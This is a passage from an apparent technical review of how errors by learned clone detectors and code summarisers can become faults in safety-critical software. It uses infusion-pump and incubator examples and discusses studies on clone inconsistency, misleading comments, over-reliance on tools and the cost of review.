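Functions that always return the same result may not be interchangeable. Suppose two functions compute the average of the last ten temperature readings. The first uses a fixed block of memory and always finishes within a millisecond, while the second requests new memory each time and occasionally takes much longer. A clone detector could correctly label them semantic clones. If an engineer then puts the second function into a control loop that must respond every two milliseconds, the loop may miss its deadline.

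Duplication can also be deliberate. In some critical systems, two teams write the same function separately, so that one team's mistake is less likely to disable both the main controller and its backup. A good detector should report the two versions as clones. An engineer who removes the duplication by making both controllers use one version also removes this protection, and every test of the function's results may still pass.

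### A description of intent taken as a description of behaviour

Consider a function from an infusion pump and a plausible summary of it:

```c
/* Summary: Stops the pump when air is detected in the line. */
void stop_on_air(void) {
    if (air_detected())
        stop_requested = 1;
}
```

The summary gives the function's purpose, but the function just sets a variable, `stop_requested`. The pump stops only when another part of the program reads that variable and acts on it. An engineer who relies on the summary might add code straight after a call to `stop_on_air` that assumes the pump has already stopped, or might delete the code that reads `stop_requested`, thinking that `stop_on_air` stops the pump by itself.

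This mistake is easy to make because the summary agrees with the function's name, which can feel like confirmation. The model may have based the summary largely on the name, as with the `get_min` function described earlier, in which case the engineer is counting the same evidence twice.

A calibrated confidence score might not help. Virk and colleagues count a summary as correct if it is similar enough to one a human would write. The pump's original developer might well have written the same sentence as a comment, so the summary would count as correct and a high score would be justified.

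### Highlighted code taken as the reason for a verdict

Highlighting can mean different things in different code tools. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) describes an experiment in which one coding assistant highlighted low-probability tokens to show where the model was uncertain. Other tools highlight the code that supposedly influenced a verdict.

Suppose a detector reports the main and backup speed checks as clones and highlights `800` and `6000` in both. An engineer could easily conclude that the tool had compared the limits and found them equal. But the detector might have reported clones even if one function had a limit of 600, and the highlighting does not rule that out.

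Models can also base their output on features that people would not recognise as reasons. Li, Zhang and colleagues call this overinterpretation in *Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?* (2022). They hid up to 80% of the input in three tasks: finding code that matches a description, summarising code and detecting duplicate bug reports. In a separate test, they searched for the smallest set of fragments from which a model could still reach its original answer. They reduced one request, "Read a text file line by line", to "red" and "lin", and the model could still find the right code.

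With 80% of the input hidden, most scores fell by no more than about 10 points. CodeBERT's score for finding Python code fell from 0.86 to 0.82, and the accuracy of HINDBR, a duplicate-report detector, fell from 96% to 89%. One summariser's BLEU score rose from 0.44 to 0.46. Another's fell from 0.25 to 0.18, which is only seven points but more than a quarter of its original score.

The study supports a narrow warning that the code an engineer considers decisive may not be what determined the model's verdict. The evidence is too weak to support the researchers' broader conclusion that the models rely on statistical patterns in the data and do not really understand the tasks. The researchers retrained the models on the reduced inputs, so the results show that the remaining fragments contain enough information to learn from, but not that a model trained on complete inputs ignores the rest. "Red"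 and "lin" are also recognisable remnants of the two most important words in the request. The models are old, and none of them was a clone detector.

### Whether explanations help

A more informative kind of explanation shows what would have changed the verdict. Cito, Murali and colleagues (2021) developed a method for this in *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code*. It looks for a small, realistic edit that would change the model's answer. One model they worked with at Facebook predicted whether a code change would slow a program down. For a change that affected many lines, the explanation could be that replacing one particular function call with another would remove the warning. The developer would then know which call to investigate.

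The edit has to look like normal code. If it produces nonsense, the model may change its answer only because it has never seen anything similar. For the two speed checks, a useful counterfactual would be a change to one of the limits that turns the verdict from "clone" to "not a clone". If no change to the limits had that effect, the engineer would know that the verdict did not depend on them.

Three engineers and researchers at Facebook tried these explanations. They could tell correct predictions from false alarms in 86% of cases and found the explanations useful in 83%. These results are promising, but a sample of three people is very limited evidence.

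Little research has been done on explanations for the tools discussed here. Cao, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Explainability for Machine/Deep Learning-based Software Engineering Research*, found 108 papers, including one on clone detection and three on code summarisation. Researchers had not agreed on how to judge the quality of an explanation.

A larger experiment suggests that explanations can raise trust without making people follow the advice more often. Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, asked 34 people with programming experience to accept or reject nine changes to Python programs. GPT-4o recommended a decision on each. Participants saw some recommendations alone, some with written reasons, and some with reasons, highlighted code and further explanations:

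| What participants saw | Average trust (out of 5) | Followed the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 66.7% |
| With reasons | 3.77 | 89.2% |
| With reasons, highlighting and further explanations | 3.99 | 77.5% |

The fullest explanations produced significantly more trust than the bare recommendation, but written reasons alone produced the clearest rise in agreement. The difference in agreement between these two kinds of explanation could be due to chance. A programming error in the random assignment also made some changes appear more often with one kind of explanation than another, which may have affected the results.

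More importantly for safety work, every recommendation matched the project maintainers' decision, so the study can't show whether explanations help people notice bad advice or make it more convincing. One participant noticed that the model's reasoning seemed to contradict its recommendation, and overruled a recommendation that matched the maintainers' decision.

### Finding errors in code that a model wrote

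How well engineers understand the code affects whether they can notice a wrong verdict or summary. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, November 2026) reports an experiment at the University of Rostock with 35 participants, including students, academic staff and professional developers.

Each participant wrote one short Java method unaided and produced another with help from an LLM chat. For a third task, they only read the description. The researchers then put mutations into the participant's two methods and into a prepared solution to the third task, and asked the participant to find them. Participants had not known they would be asked to do this, so they had no special reason to study their code.

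| | Self-written code | Code produced with the LLM | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutations found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average time on the task | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Markings that were wrong | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

Participants found 11% more mutations in code they had written themselves than in code produced with the LLM (88.5 against 80) and took 20% less time. They also understood the LLM-assisted code better than unseen code, so they had learned something from prompting for it and fitting it into the program. Using the LLM had reduced the average programming time from almost 25 minutes to under 15, which saved far more time than the extra half-minute they later spent on the LLM-assisted code. But they also missed more mutations in that code, and in critical software this could matter more than the time saved.

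Many participants did not notice a difference between how well they understood the generated code and the code they had written themselves. Before the search for mutations, 18 of 33 rated their understanding of both equally, while 12 rated their understanding of their own code higher. Ten said in interviews that they had checked the generated code only superficially. One said they moved on as soon as the tests passed.

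The experiment tested only a compressed version of Qwen3-32B, run on the researchers' own hardware with reasoning mode off and used through a chat window. With a stronger model or a coding agent, people might understand the code less, because they would have less to correct, or more, if the code were closer to what they expected. The tasks involved single methods, and participants searched for mutations in the same session, so memory probably explains part of the advantage of self-written code. Participants said they remembered the original code for 59.3% of the mutations they found in self-written code, compared with 34.3% in LLM-assisted code.

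The experiment also tested generated code, not generated summaries. The result for unseen code may be the most relevant to summaries, because maintainers often work on code they have not seen before. Participants had a correct description of what the code should do and knew the code contained errors, but still missed a third of them. An engineer with a false summary and no reason to suspect an error would probably do worse.

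### Trusting too much and trusting too little

The direct way to study over-reliance is to show people wrong output and see whether they act on it. Few studies of code tools have done this. Tufano and colleagues gave developers reviews that left out problems, and Cito and colleagues included false alarms but had only three participants. No published experiment appears to have given engineers false clone verdicts or false code summaries and measured how many they caught. Gao and colleagues propose an experiment that would partly fill this gap by combining correct and flawed recommendations with different levels of explanation.

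Engineers can also trust a tool too little. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a paper on reviewing AI-written code, draws on older automation research to argue that people may fail to use a system that would have helped them, as well as rely on one that doesn't deserve it. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, participants who saw only the model's recommendations rejected a third of them, although all the recommendations matched the maintainers' decisions. Their caution was understandable, since they had been given no reason to trust the model, but it made their decisions less accurate when judged against the maintainers'.

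Developers are often right to reject a tool's output. Those in *Automated Code Review In Practice* closed 26.2% of the tool's comments without acting on them, and some complained that it reported mistakes that were not real. But false alarms can teach people to dismiss correct reports too.

Semantic clones are especially easy to dismiss because they don't look like copies. Suppose a detector correctly reports that `rpm_in_range` does the same job as `rpm_ok`, but the engineer has just rejected a dozen false reports about functions that looked equally unrelated. If the engineer rejects this one too, the effect is the same as if the detector had missed the clone.

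## How a wrong output becomes a fault in the code

If a clone detector misses a copy of faulty code, the fault can stay in the program. If it wrongly matches two routines, an engineer may merge them and introduce a fault. A wrong summary can also lead to a new fault, as an outdated comment can. Researchers have studied missed copies and outdated comments in real programs, but in nearly all of these studies, people made the mistakes without a learned tool.

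### A missed copy

Imagine an incubator for newborn babies. Its air sensor returns a number from 0 to 1,023, and the software divides that number by 10 and subtracts 20 to get degrees Celsius, so 550 means 35 °C. A loose plug produces a reading of 0, which appears on the display as −20 °C. After a nurse reports this, an engineer adds a range check to the display routine. The heater has its own routine, which began as a copy, but somebody later rewrote it for a processor that was slow at division:

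```c
/* Display routine, with the new check */
int display_temp(void) {
    int raw = read_sensor();
    if (raw < 100 || raw > 900)
        return SENSOR_FAULT;
    return raw / 10 - 20;
}

/* Heater routine, a rewritten copy */
int heater_temp(void) {
    int t = -20;
    int n = read_sensor();
    while (n >= 10) {
        n -= 10;
        t++;
    }
    return t;
}
```

Before the repair, both routines returned the same temperature for every sensor reading. The heater routine just subtracts 10 repeatedly and counts the steps. It needs the new check even more than the display does, but it never gets one:

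1. The engineer runs a clone detector to compare the old display routine with every other function in the program.
2. The detector gives the heater routine a score of 0.38, below its threshold of 0.5, and leaves it off the list. The list does include a similar routine for skin temperature, which the engineer repairs.
3. The change impact analysis names two affected routines. The regression tests pass, because none of them simulates a loose plug while the heater is running.
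4. The engineer closes the ticket.
5. Months later, a plug works loose. The heater routine returns −20, and the controller turns the heater fully on.

The heater routine already lacked the check, so the detector did not cause the fault. But the detector's list left out that routine, and the engineer closed the ticket without fixing it. Closing the ticket also made the fault less likely to be found later, because nobody had a reason to look again. A separate thermostat that cuts the power might prevent an injury, but the fault would remain in the code. The detector made things worse only if the engineer would otherwise have found the heater routine, perhaps by searching the program for every call to `read_sensor`.

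Programmers also forget to update related code when no tool is involved. *An Empirical Study on Inconsistent Changes to Code Clones at Release Level* (Bettenburg, Shang and colleagues, 2009) describes a case in Apache Mina, a Java library for network programs. Its `putString()` method could crash a program when it handled UTF-8 text. The developers fixed `putString()` in version 0.9.3 but did not make the matching change to `getString()` until version 0.9.4. Mina's releases were 51 days apart on average.

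A missing check can be serious in other kinds of software too. *Detecting Missed Security Operations Through Differential Checking of Object-based Similar Paths* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) calls missing security operations, such as bound checks, a major cause of security-critical bugs.

### Two routines merged by mistake

Now take an infusion pump with a 50 ml syringe and two short routines that check the volume left in it:

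```c
/* Is this a possible reading? */
int reading_ok(int ml) {
    if (ml < 0)  return 0;
    if (ml > 50) return 0;
    return 1;
}

/* May the pump start? */
int start_ok(int ml) {
    return ml > 0 && ml <= 50;
}
```

The routines return different results only at 0. That reading is valid because a syringe can be empty, but the pump should not start with an empty syringe. Suppose a detector wrongly reports that the two routines do the same job, and the engineer deletes `start_ok` to reduce duplication and calls `reading_ok` in its place. The pump can now start with an empty syringe, and the patient gets no drug while the infusion appears to be running. Deleting `reading_ok` instead would also be wrong, because the software would then treat every empty syringe as a sensor error.

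Tests at −5, 10, 50 and 60 would still pass. A test at 0 would expose the mistake, and a careful programmer may well have written one for `start_ok`. But an engineer who deletes a routine often deletes its tests too, and the test at 0 would then be lost.

The program was correct before the merge, so the fault was new. The wrong verdict contributed to it, though the engineer had both routines on the screen and could have caught the mistake.

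Käfer, Wagner and Koschke (2018), in *Are There Functionally Similar Code Clones in Practice?*, asked 34 developers about functionally similar clones, which are pieces of code that do the same or a similar job but may be written quite differently. Fourteen had had problems after removing such a clone, ten had not, and ten did not answer. The researchers suggest that problems can arise when one piece of code handles errors that the other ignores.

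One pair of functions in the survey differed in this way. Both reverse a string in Java, but if the input is `null` (no string at all), one returns `null` and the other throws an exception. About 80% of the developers said they would refactor the pair to remove the duplication, and the rest said it would depend on the situation. A careful merge would keep the `null` case, which a comment above one of the functions mentions. The survey did not cover how the developers would merge the functions, so it is unclear how many would have kept the `null` case.

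### How often inconsistent copies contain faults

Copies of code, called clones, often diverge. *An Empirical Analysis of Git Commit Logs for Potential Inconsistency in Code Clones* (2024) reports that only about half of the changes to clones were made to the copies together, and classes 35% to 65% of clone pairs as potentially inconsistent. Many of these differences are deliberate. To find out how many are mistakes, somebody has to ask the developers or look for recorded faults.

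For *Do Code Clones Matter?* (2009), Juergens, Deissenboeck and colleagues examined five systems already in use and questioned their developers. The systems were three C# programs at the reinsurer Munich Re, a Cobol contract system at a life insurer, and Sysiphus, an open-source Java program. Their rule-based detector ignored names and constants and matched sequences of at least ten statements, allowing up to five to be inserted, deleted or changed. They doubled both limits for Cobol, a wordier language.

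After removing false matches by hand, the researchers had 1,427 clone groups (sets of similar pieces of code), of which 724 were inconsistent. The developers reviewed the inconsistent groups, classed 203 as unintentionally inconsistent, and found faults in 107 of these. Seventeen of the faults could crash the program or lose data, 44 caused behaviour that users could see, such as a wrong message, and 46 had effects that users could not see, such as a small memory leak.

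In one of the serious cases, from Sysiphus, somebody added a check for a missing value to one copy of a method but not the other. This is the same mistake as in the incubator, except that the two copies in Sysiphus still looked alike.

The paper reports that 28% of the inconsistent groups were unintentionally inconsistent and 15% were faulty. Both figures are slightly low because developers rated only 68 of the Cobol system's 151 inconsistent groups, and the calculation counts the other 83 as intentional. Of the 641 groups that developers rated, 32% were unintentionally inconsistent and 17% were faulty. The researchers also counted doubtful cases as intentional and harmless, so the true shares may be higher still.

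Wagner and colleagues used the same detection method but looked for faults already on record. Their three Java systems came from the car industry, but none controlled a vehicle. One managed sensors and test data, and the other two stored information about carbon dioxide emissions. The researchers linked the history of each cloned file to the company's issue tracker and found recorded faults in 10 of the 107 Type-3 clone groups.

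The 10 groups amount to 9%, although the paper reports 17%, apparently from dividing them by the 58 faulty clone groups of all types. Developers had repaired the fault consistently in every copy in five of the 10 groups. The numbers are too small to give a reliable rate, but they show that developers sometimes repair one copy and leave another.

Other studies found that cloned code was no more prone to faults than the rest of a program. In *Clones*, Rahman, Bird and Devanbu (2010) traced more than 4,700 recorded bugs in four open-source C programs, including the Apache web server and the image editor Gimp. In each program, at least about 80% of the bugs involved no cloned code.

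That figure alone does not rule out clones as a source of bugs, because cloned lines made up only 8% to 22% of the programs, and most bugs would fall outside them anyway. But Rahman and colleagues also found that, in all four programs, the lines developers changed to fix bugs were less likely to be cloned than the code as a whole. Clone groups with more than three members had fewer faults per line than smaller ones.

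Bettenburg and colleagues compared successive releases of Mina and the text editor jEdit and found that only 1% to 3% of inconsistent changes to clones led to a defect. *Clones in Deep Learning Code* (2021) found, by contrast, that cloned code in programs that use deep learning was more prone to bugs than other code. Like Rahman's team, it matched the lines changed in bug repairs with cloned lines.

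### Why the results differ

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they counted different things:

| Study | Software | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juergens and colleagues | Four insurance systems and one open-source program | Rated inconsistent groups in which developers found a fault | 107 of 641 (17%) |
| Wagner and colleagues | Three information systems for the car industry | Inconsistent groups with a recorded fault | 10 of 107 (9%) |
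| Bettenburg and colleagues | Two open-source Java programs | Inconsistent changes between releases that led to a defect | 1% to 3% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Four open-source C programs | Recorded bugs that involved any cloned code | About 20% or less |

Inconsistent clones can often be faulty even if they account for few of a program's faults. Suppose a program has 1,000 faults and 120 groups of inconsistent clones, and 20 of those groups contain one fault each. One group in six is faulty, but together the groups contain only 2% of the program's faults.

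The researchers also found faults in different ways. Juergens and colleagues asked developers to examine each difference, which could uncover faults that nobody had reported. The other three teams could find only faults that had left some trace in the project's records. Bettenburg and colleagues looked for cases where developers later made a similar change to another copy, so they did not count omissions that nobody corrected. They also compared only finished releases, so they missed mistakes that developers made and repaired between releases.

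The method in *Clones* is particularly likely to miss the fault in the incubator. It counts existing lines that a repair changes as buggy, but not lines that the repair adds. The range check consists entirely of new lines, so a repair like this would add nothing to the count of buggy cloned code. The study also counted only nearly identical pieces of at least 50 tokens. The engine-speed check used earlier has only 29 tokens, and a rewritten copy would be excluded whatever its length.

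How much developers know about their clones probably also matters. In the three systems Wagner and colleagues studied, developers who changed a Type-3 clone changed the rest of its group at the same time in 85% of cases. In the system with the most faulty groups (7 of 21), the figure was only 58%, and that system's project lead described no search for copies during repairs. In the other two systems, the figure was about 90%, and only 3 of 86 groups were faulty. One of those two teams saw warnings about duplicate code while programming, and before each change the other discussed what else might need changing.

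The Cobol developers in the study by Juergens and colleagues regularly searched for duplicates during maintenance. Developers found faults in 7% of that system's rated groups, compared with 18% in the other four systems. With so few systems, other differences between the teams could explain this, but it suggests that a reliable list of copies would be useful. It also suggests that a team that replaces its own search with an unreliable detector could know less about its clones than before.

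Wagner and colleagues found 48 Type-2 groups (matching copies of code) with recorded faults. All 48 later became Type-3 groups (inconsistent copies) and had no further recorded faults. They conclude that developers had made the repairs wherever they were needed. But a repair that makes matching copies inconsistent can't have changed every copy in the same way. The other copies may not have needed the repair, or they may still contain a fault that nobody has reported.

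An engineer who has just repaired one copy of a piece of code needs to know whether the other copies need the same repair. The average fault rate of cloned code is little help with this, and none of these studies directly measured how often the other copies need the repair. The closest figure is from a study by Juergens and colleagues, in which developers found a fault in about half of the groups of copies that had become inconsistent by accident.

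### From copied code to semantic clones

All four studies in the table used conventional detectors, which find textual copies but miss semantic clones, code that does the same thing but is written differently. Applying these results to learned detectors means assuming that what holds for textual copies also holds for semantic clones. Nobody appears to have measured how often an incomplete repair leaves a fault in a semantic clone.

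The problem could be worse for semantic clones. Developers are less likely to know that two routines do the same thing when the code looks different, and a plain text search for one may not find the other. In the survey by Käfer and colleagues, 23 of the 34 developers said they had created functionally similar code by accident, for reasons such as "developers not talking to each other". Thirty-one had come across such clones, and 23 or 24 (the paper gives both figures) had run into problems because of them. The respondents were a small group of volunteers, so their answers can't be used to estimate how common such problems are.

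However, semantic clones may share fewer faults than copies do. The heater routine lacked the range check because it began as a copy of a routine that lacked it. Routines written separately, like the duplicated controllers, are less likely to share a fault unless it comes from something both programmers relied on, such as a specification that does not mention loose plugs.

Inconsistencies between functionally similar pieces of code can point to faults. Ahmadi, Mirzazade Farkhani and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Bugs Using Your Own Code*, trained a model on the program under examination and used it to look for such inconsistencies. The method found 22 new bugs in five open-source projects, including the encryption library OpenSSL, according to Dark Reading's *Researchers Find Bugs Using Single-Codebase Inconsistencies*. That count does not show how many bugs the method missed.

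### Bugs that began with a comment

Suppose a summariser describes the incubator's heater routine like this:

> Returns the air temperature, or an error code if the sensor fails.

That is true of the repaired display routine but not of the heater routine. An engineer who believes it of the heater routine might add an alarm that sounds when that routine returns the error code. The addition would look sensible, but the alarm would never sound because the routine never returns that code.

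Wrong comments have had this effect in documented cases. *iComment* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2007) describes comments in the code of Mozilla, the project behind the Firefox browser, on the functions `PR_Write` and `PR_Recv`, which send and receive data over a network. According to the comments, both functions block, meaning that the program waits until the operation is complete. In fact, this depends on how the programmer has set up the connection. In non-blocking mode, `PR_Write` can return after sending only part of the data, and a program that assumes otherwise may never send the rest.

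According to a Mozilla bug report, false comments had misled "numerous Mozilla developers" into writing "some very wrong code". Six related functions had similar false comments. Tan and colleagues also quote a report about a comment that recommended the wrong way to release a piece of memory. Code in another file of the program released it that way.

These cases are stronger evidence of cause and effect than a statistical link would be, because developers who knew the code blamed the comments. The cases can't show how often comments lead to faults, though. The researchers found the network comments by reading Mozilla's bug database, and their tool, also called iComment, did not detect them.

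iComment extracts rules from comments about locks and function calls, then checks whether the code follows them. (A lock stops two parts of a program from changing the same data at once.) In Linux, Mozilla, Apache and Wine, which runs Windows programs on other systems, the tool reported 98 mismatches, of which 60 were real. The researchers judged that the code was wrong in 33 of these and the comment in 27.

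Six of the real mismatches were in Mozilla, and four of those were bad comments. According to one comment, the caller of a function must hold a lock, but the code released the lock before the call. When the researchers reported this, the developers confirmed that the comment was wrong, and one replied that it should have been removed. The paper does not report that the comment had caused a bug.

### Outdated comments and later bugs

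Radmanesh, Imani and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Code Comment Inconsistency on Bug Introducing*, looked for a statistical link in eight Java projects of the Apache Software Foundation. They worked in four steps:

1. They identified commits (recorded sets of changes) that repaired bugs, and used an algorithm called SZZ to trace each repair back to the commit that had probably introduced the bug.
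2. They took a random sample of these bug-introducing commits and an equal number of other commits from each project.
3. They compared each sampled commit with every commit from the previous seven days. Each method that differed became one record, with its old and new code and its old and new comment.
4. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 judged whether the new comment matched the new code. The researchers then repeated the experiment with a window of 14 days.

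The seven-day results were:

| | Records from bug-introducing commits | Records from other commits | Share from bug-introducing commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment did not match the code | 5,067 | 3,313 | 60.5% |
| Comment matched the code | 34,183 | 33,962 | 50.2% |

The researchers summarise the link with an odds ratio, which divides the odds in the first row by the odds in the second:

odds ratio = (5,067 / 3,313) / (34,183 / 33,962) = 1.52

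An odds ratio of 1 would mean no link. The paper describes inconsistent changes as about 1.5 times more likely to lead to a bug-introducing commit, but 1.5 is the ratio of the odds, not of the likelihoods. In this sample, the likelihoods were 60.5% for inconsistent changes and 50.2% for other changes, a ratio of 1.2. Both are high because the researchers chose equal numbers of commits that introduced bugs and commits that didn't. In a project where few commits introduce bugs, the ratio of the likelihoods would be closer to 1.5.

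The odds ratio fell to 1.14 for the 14-day window. The ratio was below 1 in one of the eight projects for the seven-day window and in three for the 14-day window, meaning that mismatched comments were less common in those projects' bug-introducing commits. Another table in the paper has different seven-day totals, which give a ratio of 1.42.

The results also depend on how accurately GPT-3.5 labelled the Apache records. After fine-tuning (extra training on examples of the task), it had an F1 of 88.3% on 1,000 hand-checked cases from another collection. With only a prompt, its F1 was between 55% and 62%. The paper does not make clear which version labelled the Apache records. Random errors would tend to hide a real link between mismatches and bugs. But complicated code is more likely to contain bugs, and if the model was also more likely to report mismatches there, its errors could have created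 a false link or exaggerated a real one.

Even with perfect labels, this would be a correlation. A hurried developer may both forget to update a comment and make a mistake in the code, without the comment misleading anybody. One large commit can also supply many records, so a few careless commits could greatly affect the totals.

The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain, because the researchers compared the comment with the code after the sampled commit. If a comment correctly says that a method rejects negative numbers, and the commit accidentally removes that check, the record counts as outdated even though the bug caused the mismatch.

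Radmanesh and colleagues conclude that inconsistent comments do most harm shortly after they appear. When they looked separately at the second week before a commit, they found practically no link (odds ratio 0.95). If the main problem were that comments mislead people, the link should last longer, because a comment that stays wrong should keep misleading new readers. A burst of hurried work that produces both bad comments and bugs would fit the pattern better, though the study did not test this.

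### From outdated comments to wrong summaries

This evidence concerns outdated comments written by people, so applying it to code summarisers means inferring that a model's false description could mislead an engineer in the same way. If a summary wrongly described `PR_Write` as always blocking, a programmer who believed it would probably write the same faulty code as the Mozilla developers did.

False summaries differ from outdated comments in ways that could make them more or less harmful. The version history may show when a comment became outdated, since it was usually true once, but a false summary may never have been true of any version of the code. Many programmers skip old comments, whereas a summary tends to reach an engineer who has asked for it and is about to change the code.

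A model's summary can be safer than a comment in one respect, because the engineer can discard it after use and request a new one when the code changes. A false comment stays in the file and can mislead everyone who reads it, as happened at Mozilla. If an engineer saves a false summary as a comment, it creates the same kind of code-comment inconsistency, and later readers may not know that a model wrote it.

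Whether wrong text leads to a fault also depends on how much programmers trust it. Experienced programmers know that comments go out of date, so they may check them against the code. They might be equally suspicious of a model's description, or they might assume that it matches the current code because it was just generated. No published study appears to have compared how often comments and generated descriptions lead to faults.

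### Errors traced to a learned tool

None of the studies described here traces an error by a learned code tool to a fault in a safety-critical system or to an accident. The clone studies in the table used conventional detectors, and people wrote the comments at Mozilla. In the Apache study, a model labelled existing comments and had no part in writing the code.

This does not show that such faults are rare, because ordinary records would seldom reveal them. If the incubator overheated, investigators would probably name the missing range check as the cause. The version history would show that an engineer had repaired the display routine months earlier. To connect the fault with the clone detector, the investigators would also need the list the detector produced on the day of the repair and some record that the engineer had relied on it.

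## What tool errors cost in maintenance

Errors by a learned code tool take up time even when none becomes a fault, because somebody has to check every output, right or wrong. In critical software, a wrong output that gets past the check can take far more work, since repairing it late means repeating tests, reviews and safety paperwork. Recent studies of AI coding tools have found large gains in output and little sign that developers undo more of their changes afterwards. But those studies cover ordinary software, and the number of undone changes is a poor measure of subtle faults.

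### A simple account

A team can estimate whether a tool is worth using by comparing three amounts of time:

net saving = C × s − N × k − W × b × L

- C is the number of correct outputs, and s is the time each one saves compared with working without the tool.
- N is the number of outputs that somebody checks, and k is the time each check takes. N includes the correct outputs, because nobody knows in advance which ones they are.
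- W is the number of wrong outputs, b is the share of them that engineers believe, and L is the average cost of believing one. L counts only harm that would not have happened without the tool.

W includes missed clones. An engineer "believes" a missed clone by treating the tool's list as complete, and checking the reports on that list won't reveal the clones it left out.

*On the costs and profit of software defect prediction* (Herbold, 2019) sets out a fuller model for tools that predict which files contain faults. The model adds the costs of introducing and running the tool, but leaves out the cost of correcting the fault, which the team has to pay anyway. It counts a fault that spans several files as caught only if the tool flags all of them. Similarly, a repair to cloned code should count as complete only if it fixes every affected copy.

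### 455 hours of checking

The detector in the earlier base-rate example produces 5,465 reports on a program with 1,000 methods, and 475 of them are real clones. If each report takes five minutes to check:

5,465 × 5 minutes = 27,325 minutes, or about 455 hours

That is more than eleven working weeks for one person, or 58 minutes for each real clone. The detector also misses 25 clones.

A higher threshold means less checking but more missed clones. The table uses invented figures for two higher thresholds, on the assumption that each real clone found saves one hour and each missed clone adds an average of either 2 or 20 hours of work. Most missed clones do no harm, so an average of 2 hours could mean a 1% chance of a 200-hour problem, and an average of 20 hours could mean a 1% chance of a 2,000-hour problem.

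| Threshold | Real clones found | False reports | Hours of checking | Clones missed | Net hours saved if a miss costs 2 hours | Net hours saved if a miss costs 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 475 | 4,990 | 455 | 25 | −30 | −480 |
| Higher | 450 | 1,497 | 162 | 50 | 188 | −712 |
| Highest | 400 | 499 | 75 | 100 | 125 | −1,675 |

Raising the threshold from its original level to the highest saves 380 hours of checking but increases missed clones from 25 to 100. If each missed clone adds 2 hours of work, the middle threshold is best. If each adds 20 hours, relying on the detector loses time at every threshold, and the original one loses the least despite requiring 455 hours of checking. A threshold that suits an office program could therefore be wrong for a pump controller, even if the detector is equally accurate on both.

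The table also assumes that engineers never accept a false report. If they accepted 1% of the 4,990 false reports at the original threshold, about 50 pairs of different routines would pass as clones. People disagree about such reports. *A Machine Learning Based Framework for Code Clone Validation* (Mostaeen, Roy and colleagues, 2020) describes a survey in which several people judged the same 105 pairs. One rejected 5 of them, while three others rejected between 23 and 25.

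### How long checks take in practice

Five minutes per report is a guess, and the time real checks take varies widely. The judge who sorted the file-copying methods for BigCloneBench spent about 13 seconds on each. According to Mostaeen and colleagues, checking 2% of the reports from six clone detectors on eight programs took 77 hours for an earlier benchmark.

The best industrial figures concern bug alarms from a conventional static analyser. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, interviewed five developers and reviewers at the Chinese technology company Tencent. One person took about 10 minutes to check each alarm, and a second person checked those the first judged false. If each of the 5,465 clone reports took two such rounds, or 20 minutes, checking them all would take more than 1,800 hours.

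Du and colleagues also tested LLMs as a filter on 433 past alarms, of which 328 were false and 105 were real bugs. The best method combined an LLM with an analysis of whether the program could ever reach the reported fault. With Claude Opus 4, it removed 94% of the false alarms, kept 88% of the real bugs, and cost about 12 cents per alarm.

If a false alarm takes two rounds of review and a real one takes one, checking all 433 alarms by hand takes about 127 hours, and checking only those the filter leaves takes about 22. The filter saves 105 hours but discards about 13 real bugs, or one for every eight hours saved. The paper suggests that a version using DeepSeek-R1 could replace at least one round of human review "without compromising reliability", but that version discarded about 15 of the 105 real bugs. Losing some real bugs to save review time may be worthwhile for the advertising software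 in the study, but it would be hard to defend for an infusion pump.

A wrong dismissal can also be permanent. *Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools* (2026), a review of research on security checkers, describes the usual practice of putting dismissed alarms on an ignore list so that the tool stops reporting them. If a dismissed alarm was real, it becomes a false negative.

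### Late repairs in critical systems

At the control-system company that Borg and colleagues studied, developers bundle new work early in a project and write one impact analysis for all of it. Once the code is complete and formal verification begins, each correction becomes a separate issue.

Most of the engineers estimated that an impact analysis takes between one hour and two days on average. One senior engineer estimated that a normal issue takes about a working week to resolve, including four hours for the analysis. Going back to an old analysis is also slow, and a junior developer described having to update one after half a year.

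In the incubator example, a detector that listed the heater routine would have let the engineer repair both routines in one change, with one analysis and one round of tests. If the fault is found after release, the manufacturer must open a new issue, do another analysis, run more regression tests, revise the safety case and install the new version on incubators that hospitals are already using. This would probably take considerably longer than the working week estimated for a normal issue.

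No published study appears to estimate what it costs a team to redo the required tests, reviews and certification evidence after one late change. The cost of a missed clone is equally uncertain. Juergens and colleagues called the effect of clones on maintenance effort the most important question for future research, and their own study counted faults rather than hours. A team will have to use its own records to get a realistic L for the formula.

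### More code, less review

Most recent measurements concern AI tools that write code, not clone detectors or summarisers. They are still useful here because generated code also needs checking, often by the same engineers.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a business-software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests (proposed changes that the team has accepted into the shared code). The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI may not account for all of that rise. Comparing developers with colleagues in the same month, the researchers attribute an increase of roughly 1.5 times to each developer's own use of the tools.

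Human review did not keep up with the number of pull requests, which tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from 19% to 84%. In the formula's terms, N rose and the company kept pace partly by cutting human checks, which could easily raise b.

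The gains were also smaller in older code, where maintainers of critical systems mostly work. Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, a difference from zero that could be due to chance. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not be the whole explanation.

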